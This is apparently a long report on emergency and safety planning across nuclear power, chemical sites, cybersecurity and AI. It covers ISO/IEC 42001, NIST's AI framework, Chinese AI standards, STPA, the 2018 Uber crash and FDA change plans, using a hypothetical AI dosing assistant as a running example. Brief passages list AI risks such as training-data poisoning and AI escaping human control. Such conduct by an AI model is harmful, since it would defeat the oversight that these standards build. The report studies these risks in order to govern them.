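The plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once its instruments show it has passed an action level, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. When officials decide to warn the public, the sirens and other alerts should reach nearly everyone nearby within about 15 minutes. Officials have no fixed deadline for making that decision, although the response at Three Mile Island went wrong at that stage.

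The rule sets two planning zones. Within about 10 miles, authorities prepare to protect people from the radioactive plume, and within about 50 miles they prepare to keep contaminated food and milk off the market. A federal task force had proposed both distances in 1978. It calculated that in most accidents, doses beyond 10 miles would be too low to justify an evacuation. For the remaining accidents, it expected responders to extend their efforts farther out.

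Each plant holds a full exercise every two years. NRC evaluators grade the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluators grade the state and local teams. If the NRC finds that preparedness has become inadequate and the owner does not fix the problem within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down. No American plant has had to evacuate its neighbours since 1979, so most of the evidence that the plans work comes from these exercises. This evidence is imperfect because participants usually know the date in advance and there is no real danger.

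Making licences depend on emergency plans also gave local governments a kind of veto. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to plan for the new Shoreham reactor. The NRC amended its rule in 1987 to let an owner submit its own plan, and to presume that local officials would generally follow it in a real emergency. That presumption is plausible, but it doesn't increase the number of cars the roads can carry. Shoreham never entered commercial service.

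### Fukushima and the size of the zone

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japanese planners had mostly prepared for an accident at one reactor in otherwise normal conditions, but the roads were damaged and the telephones were unreliable. The government's local command centre, about five kilometres from the plant, lacked filters against radioactive particles, and the staff had to abandon it.

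The authorities widened the evacuation from 2 to 20 kilometres within a day. Hospitals inside the zone moved frail patients without enough vehicles or medical staff. A parliamentary inquiry counted 60 deaths among hospital and care home patients by the end of the month. No resident is known to have died of radiation in that period. The evacuation protected people from radiation, but for some patients it was more dangerous than staying.

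After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked American reactor owners whether they had the staff and communications to handle accidents at several reactors at once when the surrounding infrastructure was damaged. During the crisis, it had advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles from the plant, five times the evacuation planning distance in the United States. The two distances are compatible if the 10-mile zone is only a starting point, but a county 30 miles from an American reactor may never have rehearsed an evacuation.

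The NRC has since moved towards smaller zones. Its *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative framework in which the owner calculates the zone from possible doses and demonstrates performance in drills. If the plume zone ends at the site boundary, the off-site planning standards don't apply. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed opening performance-based planning to all reactor types, and it was aiming for a final review around the turn of the year (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The agency argues that plans fitted to the actual risk will give greater assurance (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

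A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so a smaller emergency zone makes sense in principle. But the two-mile zone at Three Mile Island was also based on a calculation, and although the actual release was smaller than calculated, officials considered evacuating people much further out because they did not know what the reactor would do next. Owners who size a zone by expected dose need to allow for that uncertainty.

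### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976, a chemical reactor overheated at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin. The authorities did not learn about the dioxin for more than a week, and the first families left 16 days after the release. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease.

The European directive of 1982, which the EU has since replaced twice, divides planning between the operator of a site and the public authorities. At sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, the operator writes an internal plan for the site and gives the authorities the information they need for an external plan. The operator must act on its plan without delay when a major accident happens or when an uncontrolled event could lead to one. Under the current version, from 2012, authorities must identify neighbouring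 sites where one accident could set off another. They may decide not to write an external plan if the operator's safety report shows no danger outside the site, but they must give reasons.

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped as gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed several thousand people, and estimates of the eventual toll are much higher. A wet cloth over the face would have given some protection, but people living beside the plant did not know that, and doctors did not know what their patients had inhaled. The following August, a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital.

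Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Under this law, states set up local emergency planning committees, with members from the police, fire service, hospitals, news media, community groups and chemical companies. A company that holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance must tell the committee, appoint a coordinator and report releases immediately. The committee writes a plan for its district and reviews it every year.

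The committees have had mixed results. Congress gave them no regular budget, and a 1994 George Washington University survey classed about a fifth of them as inactive. Michael Lindell, a psychologist who studied committees in the Midwest, found that their internal organisation and working atmosphere mattered as well as their resources. These studies mostly measure whether committees meet and plan, which is easier to count than injuries avoided.

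In April 2013 a fertiliser store caught fire in West, Texas. The owner had declared the store's ammonium nitrate to officials under the 1986 law, but the volunteer firefighters who responded had no plan for it and did not realise that it might explode. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders.

### One commander and one vocabulary

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days and destroyed more than 700 buildings. Fire crews from different agencies arrived with incompatible radios and separate chains of command. They also used the same words differently, so "tanker" could mean a lorry carrying water or an aircraft dropping it.

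Federal, state and local fire services then developed the Incident Command System. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and formally hands it over when someone more senior comes, so there is always a commander. The commander oversees sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor manages roughly three to seven people. When several agencies have legal authority, their commanders agree on one set of objectives. Since the mid-2000s, the federal government has required states to adopt the system to receive preparedness grants.

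A single commander would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the Kemeny Commission found that communications improved only when Harold Denton of the NRC arrived as the sole source of information. But the disaster researchers Buck, Trainor and Aguirre studied nine disasters and concluded in 2006 that the incident command system works best among responders who have trained together and already trust each other. It works less well with volunteers and organisations that have never used it, which would include most hospitals' software suppliers.

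### From the Morris worm to SP 800-61

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. By a rough estimate at the time, it reached 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. It deleted nothing, but ran so many copies of itself that the machines slowed drastically. A friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping it, but they reached many administrators too late, partly because the administrators had disconnected their computers from the network to protect them.

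Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first guidance on such teams in 1991. It replaced that guidance in 2004 with a guide called SP 800-61, with revisions up to April 2025, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

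The 2012 revision divides the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. (China's emergency law also has four phases, but they run from prevention to reconstruction.) Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The hospital should already have backups and a list of its computers. Staff find out which machines are affected, disconnect them, remove the malicious program, close the hole it came through and restore the files. They often find another infected machine and have to return to detection. Finally, they meet to discuss what to change, and those changes go into preparing for the next incident.

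*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision, explains why NIST abandoned this cycle. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent and recovery can take months, so an organisation that waits for a final meeting to discuss its lessons applies them too late. The new version uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from any function are used immediately to improve all six.

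The revision also drops most of the technical instructions, because they vary too much and go out of date too quickly. NIST still tells organisations to write down who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. A small hospital might find the older guide more useful during an emergency. NIST lets organisations keep whichever response cycle suits them.

SP 800-61 is voluntary for private companies, but US law requires federal agencies to maintain incident procedures. In the EU, companies must generally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, and providers of essential services must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

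The evidence that incident plans save money comes largely from industry. In a 2022 IBM survey, data breaches cost an average of $2.66 million less at organisations that had a response team and tested their plan than at those that had no team and did not test a plan. Organisations that test their plans are probably better run in other ways, and IBM sells incident response services, so the true effect may be much smaller.

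### The parts that recur

| | American nuclear plants | Large EU chemical sites | Computer incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Instrument readings set in advance, or the emergency director's judgement | A major accident, or an uncontrolled event that could cause one | Signs of a breach, which staff have to interpret |
| Authority | Emergency director on site; public officials outside | Named people on site; public authorities outside | Whoever the organisation's policy authorises |
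| First notice | 15 minutes after declaring the emergency | As soon as practicable | 24 or 72 hours under EU law |
| Outside coordination | State and local governments, FEMA | Local authorities and neighbouring sites | Service providers, customers and regulators |
| Drills | Every two years, with outside graders | At least every three years | Periodic, and mostly at the organisation's discretion |
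| Review | Correction of faults found in exercises | Revision at least every three years | Continuous |

The deadlines for reactors look stricter, but when a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The EU's computing deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so an organisation that monitors badly gets more time. The nuclear rule mostly prevents this by also limiting the time between an instrument reading and the declaration of an emergency. For the dosing assistant, the deadline should start when the number of reported excessive doses passes the limit, even if no manager at the vendor has read the reports.

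### How far the analogy holds

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research are good templates for advanced AI because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people. Under the proposal, a developer would first write a safety case, an argument that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

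That definition handles the trigger problem well because it covers near misses and doesn't require anyone to list every failure beforehand. But it works only if the safety case is specific. If a developer claims only that its system is "acceptably safe", hardly any single event will weaken the claim. Similar death tolls are a good reason to require a plan, but what goes in the plan should depend more on how an accident develops than on how many people it kills.

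A reactor stays in one place, so planners can draw an emergency planning zone around it, and its fuel heats up and melts according to known physics, often over hours. Faulty software can affect hospitals on three continents at once without affecting another hospital across the street from one of them. The nearest equivalent of a planning zone would be an up-to-date list of every customer running each version, with a 24-hour phone number for each customer.

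Stopping software can be easier than stopping a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling for days. If the dosing assistant runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can switch it off everywhere within minutes. But if people have copied the model onto their own machines, nobody can recall every copy, and some will be in countries where the responsible agency has no authority. Computer security is therefore a better guide to containment than nuclear power, which is more useful as a guide to declared emergency classes, outside graders and the power to withhold a licence.

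An emergency response in nuclear power or AI can also cause harm. Patients died during the Fukushima evacuation. Similarly, a hospital that switches off its AI dosing assistant after three years could endanger patients if its printed drug list is out of date and the younger doctors have never used it. The hospital should therefore practise working without the assistant, preferably on a busy ward and at night.

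## The first general AI standards and their division into layers, 2017 to 2025

ISO and IEC began work on general AI standards in October 2017, when their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, created an AI subcommittee called SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok. According to JTC 1, the subcommittee first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes its own standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees on AI, and each member country has one vote. In December 2020, ISO listed six published SC 42 standards and 22 more in development. The standards seller iTeh has since counted 45 (*ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*).

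### Why vocabulary and process came first

The list of planned work in an overview by SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, starts with foundational concepts and reference architectures. It also includes management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes (Diab), but not limits on how often an AI system may fail.

One reason is that people used the same words differently. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in 2022 and defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in any circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, uses a narrower sense that covers conditions such as interference or a harsh environment. The vendor of the dosing assistant could test it on misspelt drug names and missing body weights and claim some robustness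 in the Chinese sense, but no amount of testing could show that it would maintain its performance in any circumstances.

A performance limit also has to suit a particular use. SC 42 covers both film recommendations and drug doses, and an error rate that is acceptable for films would kill patients if applied to doses. It made sense to leave such limits to the committees for medical devices, vehicles and other fields. Those committees need agreed tests, but *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, found that the industry still had no common test methods, datasets or metrics. Different laboratories' results are therefore hard to compare. Organisations can adopt a process standard without agreeing on a test.

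In 2019 most Chinese AI security standards concerned specific applications, such as face recognition and autonomous driving, and TC260 complained that general ones were missing. It wanted drafters to begin with the most urgent needs and use security incidents as a guide. Smart door locks were among its first candidates, probably because it's easy to tell when a lock has failed.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

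SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Its first three clauses cover scope and terms, and clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the dosing assistant's vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which AI activities the system covers and whose needs matter | List the assistant, the hospitals and their patients |
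| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name the director who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose safeguards, set objectives | Record overdose as a risk and choose a maximum-dose check |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation | Hire a pharmacist to write test cases |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments, including after significant changes | Reassess the assistant when the developer replaces the model |
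| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Check whether staff investigated every reported overdose |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Fix a fault in unit conversion and add a test for it |

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation compares its safeguards with the list and must justify leaving out any control. One control is a plan for telling users about incidents, but it has no fixed deadline such as the 15-minute limit for American nuclear reactors.

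Certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO or IEC. A company hires one, and its auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and sample records. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit every year. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and follows up failures, but only within the scope printed on it, which for a vendor with five products could be the management of just one.

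The certificate doesn't show that the assistant suggests correct doses. The vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it decided to tolerate one excessive dose in 1,000 suggestions, an auditor could question its reasoning, but the standard sets no stricter limit. A hospital that wants to know the error rate has to ask for test results.

There is little evidence yet on whether certified AI companies cause less harm. ISO 9001, a much older standard that covers quality management rather than safety, offers a rough comparison. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that companies that adopted it were more likely afterwards to report no injuries eligible for compensation, but they found no evidence that total injury costs changed. This is weak evidence at best that certifying AI companies reduces harm.

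### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. It has four functions, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, describe in detail:

- Govern: set policies, roles and responsibilities for managing risk.
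- Map: work out where and how people will use the system, and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: test the system and rate how trustworthy it is.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and whether to avoid, reduce or accept each one.

For the dosing assistant, mapping should reveal that hospitals also treat children and people with failing kidneys. The vendor would then measure the error rate for each group. If the rate were too high for children, managing the risk could mean blocking the assistant for them. Governing would already have established who makes that decision.

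Like ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. But it recommends that developers and users safely stop when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk. It also includes ways to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and procedures for recovering from previously unknown risks. An organisation could build an emergency plan on these, but it would have to add its own triggers and deadlines.

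Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their supplement because NIST's guidance is generic. The supplement, which is voluntary too, adds minimum steps for developers of general-purpose models, such as having testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities. They also want developers to track important risks that nobody can measure yet.

A state can give companies a legal advantage for following voluntary guidance. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

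CAICT criticises both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework for abstract requirements that developers struggle to put into practice. In CAICT's own tests, language models "hallucinated" (produced false or unfounded output) at rates above 10%. Neither document includes a threshold for judging whether 10% is too high. The acceptable rate arguably depends on the use, so someone would have to set it for each one.

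### How Chinese agencies divide the field

The four functions in NIST's framework are kinds of work that a company can do on any part of an AI system. Chinese agencies have instead tried several times to divide the system itself.

TC260 wrote its 2019 white paper with Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, IBM's Chinese subsidiary and other contributors. The paper proposed six groups of standards: foundations, such as terminology; data, algorithms and models; technology and systems; management and services; testing and evaluation; and products and applications. It placed emergency response under management and services, as part of running a system safely after launch. TC260 also recommended an early-warning mechanism for especially dangerous AI risks, starting with a catalogue of those risks.

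China's industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which describe the AI industry as four layers. The foundation layer supplies computing power, algorithms and data, and the framework layer above it supplies the software tools for building models. The model and application layers come next. These layers describe who supplies what, and the ministry did not use them to assign safety duties. It sorted the standards into seven other groups, including one for safety and governance. Putting safety in its own group gives specialists a clear remit, but it also makes it easier for the people drafting a healthcare standard to treat safety as someone else's job.

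TC260 took another approach in its draft AI Safety Standards System, which was open for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. SESEC (2025), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that the draft matches standards to the risks TC260 had listed the previous September. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides these risks into three kinds inherent in the technology and four that come from its use.

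Model and algorithm risks include bias, hallucination and decisions nobody can explain. Data risks include careless labelling and "poisoning", where an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. System risks cover software flaws, attacks on computing infrastructure and interruptions in chip supply. Among the application risks, "cyberspace" covers false content and cyberattacks, while "real-world" covers physical and economic harm, including help with making weapons. "Cognitive" risks include propaganda and feeds that only confirm what people already believe. "Ethical" risks range from discrimination to AI escaping human control.

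The inherent risks are mostly causes and the application risks mostly effects, so one accident can appear under both. If the dosing assistant invents a dose and a patient dies, the invented dose is a model risk and the death is a real-world risk. This overlap makes risks harder to count, but it's useful because the developer and the hospital can each find the accident in their own part of the list.

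The table compares the three schemes with the four layers used here. The last row shows what falls between the layers.

| Layer | TC260's white paper, 2019 | MIIT's industry guide, 2024 | TC260's draft system, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Algorithms and models; technology and systems | Framework and model layers, plus algorithms and computing power from the foundation layer | Model and algorithm risks; system risks |
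| Data | Data, in one group with algorithms and models | Data, from the foundation layer | Data risks |
| Product | Products, in one group with applications | No separate layer | No separate risk type |
| Application | Applications | Application layer | Cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks |
| Between layers | Supply chains and emergency response (under management and services); testing | Safety and governance (a separate group of standards) | Flaws inherited from a reused model (under cyberspace); loss of control (under ethical) |

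None of the three schemes has a separate layer for the product. MIIT has a group of standards for products and services, but most of them set technical requirements for things like robots, vehicles and phones. The dosing assistant's screen and manual would have no obvious place in any of the schemes, even though a badly designed order form can turn a model's error into an overdose.

The risks in the last row are hard to place because several parties contribute to them. A flaw in a general-purpose model can start with the developer, pass to the vendor that adapts the model, and harm a patient in the hospital. Whether people lose control of an AI system depends on what the model can do, which tools the vendor connects to it, and which permissions the user grants.

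In December 2024, TC260's plan contained 43 current and proposed standards projects, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). By the time of the consultation, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three guidelines, and was working on its first mandatory standard. In September 2025, it replaced the risk framework with a second version that moves from a fixed list of risks to managing risks over a system's whole life, according to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025).

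### The argument over layers

The main argument for layers is that each duty should go to someone who can carry it out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take on a task if it has enough information and ability to do it, or much more than others in the supply chain. CAICT points out that a company that builds on someone else's model often doesn't know what data or settings went into it, and can only add safeguards around it afterwards. A law that made a hospital that uses such a model responsible for its training data would give the hospital a duty it could not meet.

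The argument against layers is that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. Suppose a patient should get 100 mg of a drug every eight hours, or 300 mg a day. The developer releases a new model that gives daily totals instead of single doses. The assistant correctly suggests 300 mg a day, but the order form treats the number as a single dose, so the patient gets 300 mg every eight hours, three times the intended dose. The vendor's safety check lets the order through because the maximum single dose is 400 mg. The developer's accuracy test, the vendor's dose check and the hospital's drug list are all correct.

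Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for accidents of this kind. Mylius argues for using it on advanced AI, because splitting a complex system into components misses dangers that arise from how they interact. It has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a poisoned patient, and the hazard is a wrong dose in an active order.
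2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback comes back. The developer controls the model version, the vendor controls the assistant and the doctor controls the order. Reports of wrong doses should travel back the other way.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if someone takes it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short. A model update could be dangerous if it changes the dose format, or if it arrives before the vendor has tested it.
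4. They work out how each dangerous action could come about. Perhaps the developer announced the new format, but nobody at the vendor read the announcement.

Supporters of layers could reply that STPA only produces a list of problems, each of which still needs an owner. STPA's supporters could answer that a duty has to be identified before anyone can be given responsibility for it. If each company examines only its own layer, no one is likely to notice that the model and the order form use different dose formats.

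A more practical objection is the amount of work the analysis takes. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers and can't draw a diagram for each. Mylius notes that analysts can start with the worst losses and add others later. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but it is one company's judgement in hindsight, and the pilot examined the reliability of services, not harm to people.

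Analysts can use STPA to trace how a model's wrong answer reaches a patient, but not to find out why the model gave that answer. Mylius proposes using it alongside tests of the model.

The two approaches are compatible, because STPA helps to find duties and layers help to assign them. For the dosing assistant, the vendor is the natural choice to do the analysis, since it deals with both the developer and the hospitals. It could then make one party responsible for each problem. The developer would announce any change of format in advance, the vendor would keep the old model running until the new one had passed its tests, and the hospital's order form would show "every eight hours" next to the dose. The vendor would need a contract that bars the developer from replacing the model without notice.

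## Application safety: vehicles, medical devices and AI agents, 2018 to 2026

A contract that requires a developer to announce model updates doesn't establish that the updated model is safe in a hospital ward or a car. Engineers try to establish the safety of ordinary software with functional safety methods, but these start from a written specification of what the system must do, which a machine-learning model doesn't have.

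The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes the difficulties of applying functional safety methods to AI. In an ordinary braking program, an engineer can point to the requirement to stop for pedestrians, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. In a trained model, examples replace the requirement, and no particular line of code deals with pedestrians. After an accident, engineers can usually trace an ordinary program's decision through its code, but they can rarely do so with a large neural network. Correcting one mistake can also change the model's other behavior. If engineers add pictures of cyclists to the training data, for example, the model may start treating pedestrians differently. A model that did well in summer may do badly in winter if its training data contained no snow.

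Some older functional safety standards forbid AI altogether, according to TR 5469. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that developers need alternative safety arguments, but acknowledges that there is no agreed good practice yet. The car industry has done the most to develop such arguments, and a fatal crash in 2018 shows why it needed them.

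### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

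| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
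| 1.2 | The software classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel at 39 mph |

The system reported no faults during the trip. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path.

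Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a crash, the car would only slow down gently and leave the driver to respond. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. The tyres had enough grip on the road to stop it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed.

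The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its cars, and it rarely checked the videos of its drivers. It should not have relied on one person as the final safeguard, because a driver's inattention was foreseeable.

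Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But software that handles one reconstructed crash may still fail in other unusual situations.

### ISO 21448: harm without a malfunction

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A company could have followed it fully and still missed the danger in Tempe, where nothing had malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching television.

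Engineers first describe what the system should do and where it will operate. They then look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that turn a limitation into a danger, such as low sun shining into a camera. If the risk is unreasonable, they must improve the design or restrict the system's use. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards through analysis and redesign, and try to uncover unknown ones through road trials and varied simulations.

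Uber would have had to list a person walking a bicycle across the road as a triggering condition. This was a fairly ordinary case. The median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, and the city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on that stretch, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

Driving more miles was a poor way to find the problem. Uber's cars had already covered the route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had gone well and the software had never changed, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that the car failed on no more than about one trip in 17,000. A short meeting about the ways people cross roads would have cost less and been more useful.

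The standard's main weakness is that nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown. The manufacturer also sets its own target for the remaining risk, so an outsider has to check whether the target is strict enough.

### UL 4600: a safety case for autonomous products

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case like those of the oil industry. The manufacturer might claim, for example, that the car avoids pedestrians wherever they cross. The standard sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the manufacturer must deal with each item or explain why it doesn't apply. An assessor independent of the designers checks the case. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are on the road.

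UL 4600 would not strictly have covered Uber's test, because the standard is for vehicles that no human supervises. If Uber had applied it anyway, it would have had to justify in writing its reliance on a single driver and the loss of the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber's own videos would have been evidence against its case for relying on a single driver.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod review found. The lists in UL 4600 help because an assessor can at least see which items the manufacturer left out. There is little evidence on whether the standard prevents crashes. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is good evidence that such cars can be safe, but it doesn't show how much any particular standard contributed.

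UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are voluntary. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require a risk plan and expert review before it allows a company to test on public roads. It also recommended that the federal road safety agency make its voluntary safety assessments compulsory. The NTSB cannot enforce either recommendation.

### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 applies to safety functions in any industry. It gives guidance, not requirements, so a company can't certify that it complies. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unaltered national edition.)

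The report classifies an AI component by its role and by how well engineers can check it. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety function itself. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is fully separated. Class I covers AI that engineers can check with existing standards, and class II covers AI that needs additional methods. For class III, the report identifies no adequate methods, except at level D, where the existing standards are enough.

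In the dosing assistant, the safety function is the separate code that blocks excessive doses. The language model can't alter that code, but it fits level C rather than level D because it can change how often the code has to act. TR 5469 gives this effect as an example of level C. The code misses a small fraction of the overdoses it receives, so if an update makes the model propose ten times as many, ten times as many reach the order form. The vendor therefore can't ignore the model's quality just because the code is reliable.

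For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers decide which properties are required, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. They then combine the criteria into an overall argument.

For Uber's car, the data stage would have meant collecting enough examples of people walking bicycles across roads at night. At the learning stage, engineers would have checked that small variations in the input did not change the classification, and the software would have failed this check with Herzberg. At the output stage, they could have added a brake that worked regardless of the classification. The report also treats human supervision as fallible. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because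 it seems too cautious.

The planned successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. Once the requirements are final, assessors will be able to check products against them. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing. A committee draft normally needs further work and another vote before publication.

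ISO/PAS 8800 extends two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to machine learning. ISO (2024) published it as a "publicly available specification", which is faster to produce and more provisional than a full standard. A manufacturer has to translate the vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the model and its data, argue that the model meets them, and keep monitoring it on the road. Under the specification, Uber would have had to state a requirement to detect people outside crosswalks before deciding which pictures to collect. The manufacturer still chooses the acceptable error rate.

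### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device in a particular form, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This process works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

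In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without another submission. If a change goes beyond the plan or fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The device must also keep the same intended use.

US law exempts some software for doctors if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Suppose the dosing assistant does not qualify, and the developer releases a new version of the underlying model. The vendor's plan might require the new model to pass the same 30,000-case test that supports a limit of one excessive dose in 10,000. But if children account for 3% of the cases, the test includes only 900 children's cases, enough to support a limit of one in 300. To support the same limit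 for children, the vendor would need 30,000 children's cases.

The vendor should also compare the old and new models case by case. The new model might correct 50 wrong doses but introduce 10 new ones, making some patients less safe even though the average improves. After the tests, the vendor could introduce the new model at one hospital first and return to the old one if errors rise.

The plan works only if the old model remains available. If the new model fails its tests in May and the developer withdraws the old one in June, the vendor has to switch the assistant off or ask the FDA to review a device that the vendor knows has a problem. A vendor should therefore secure access to the old version for longer than it would take to fix the problem and get a new submission through FDA review.

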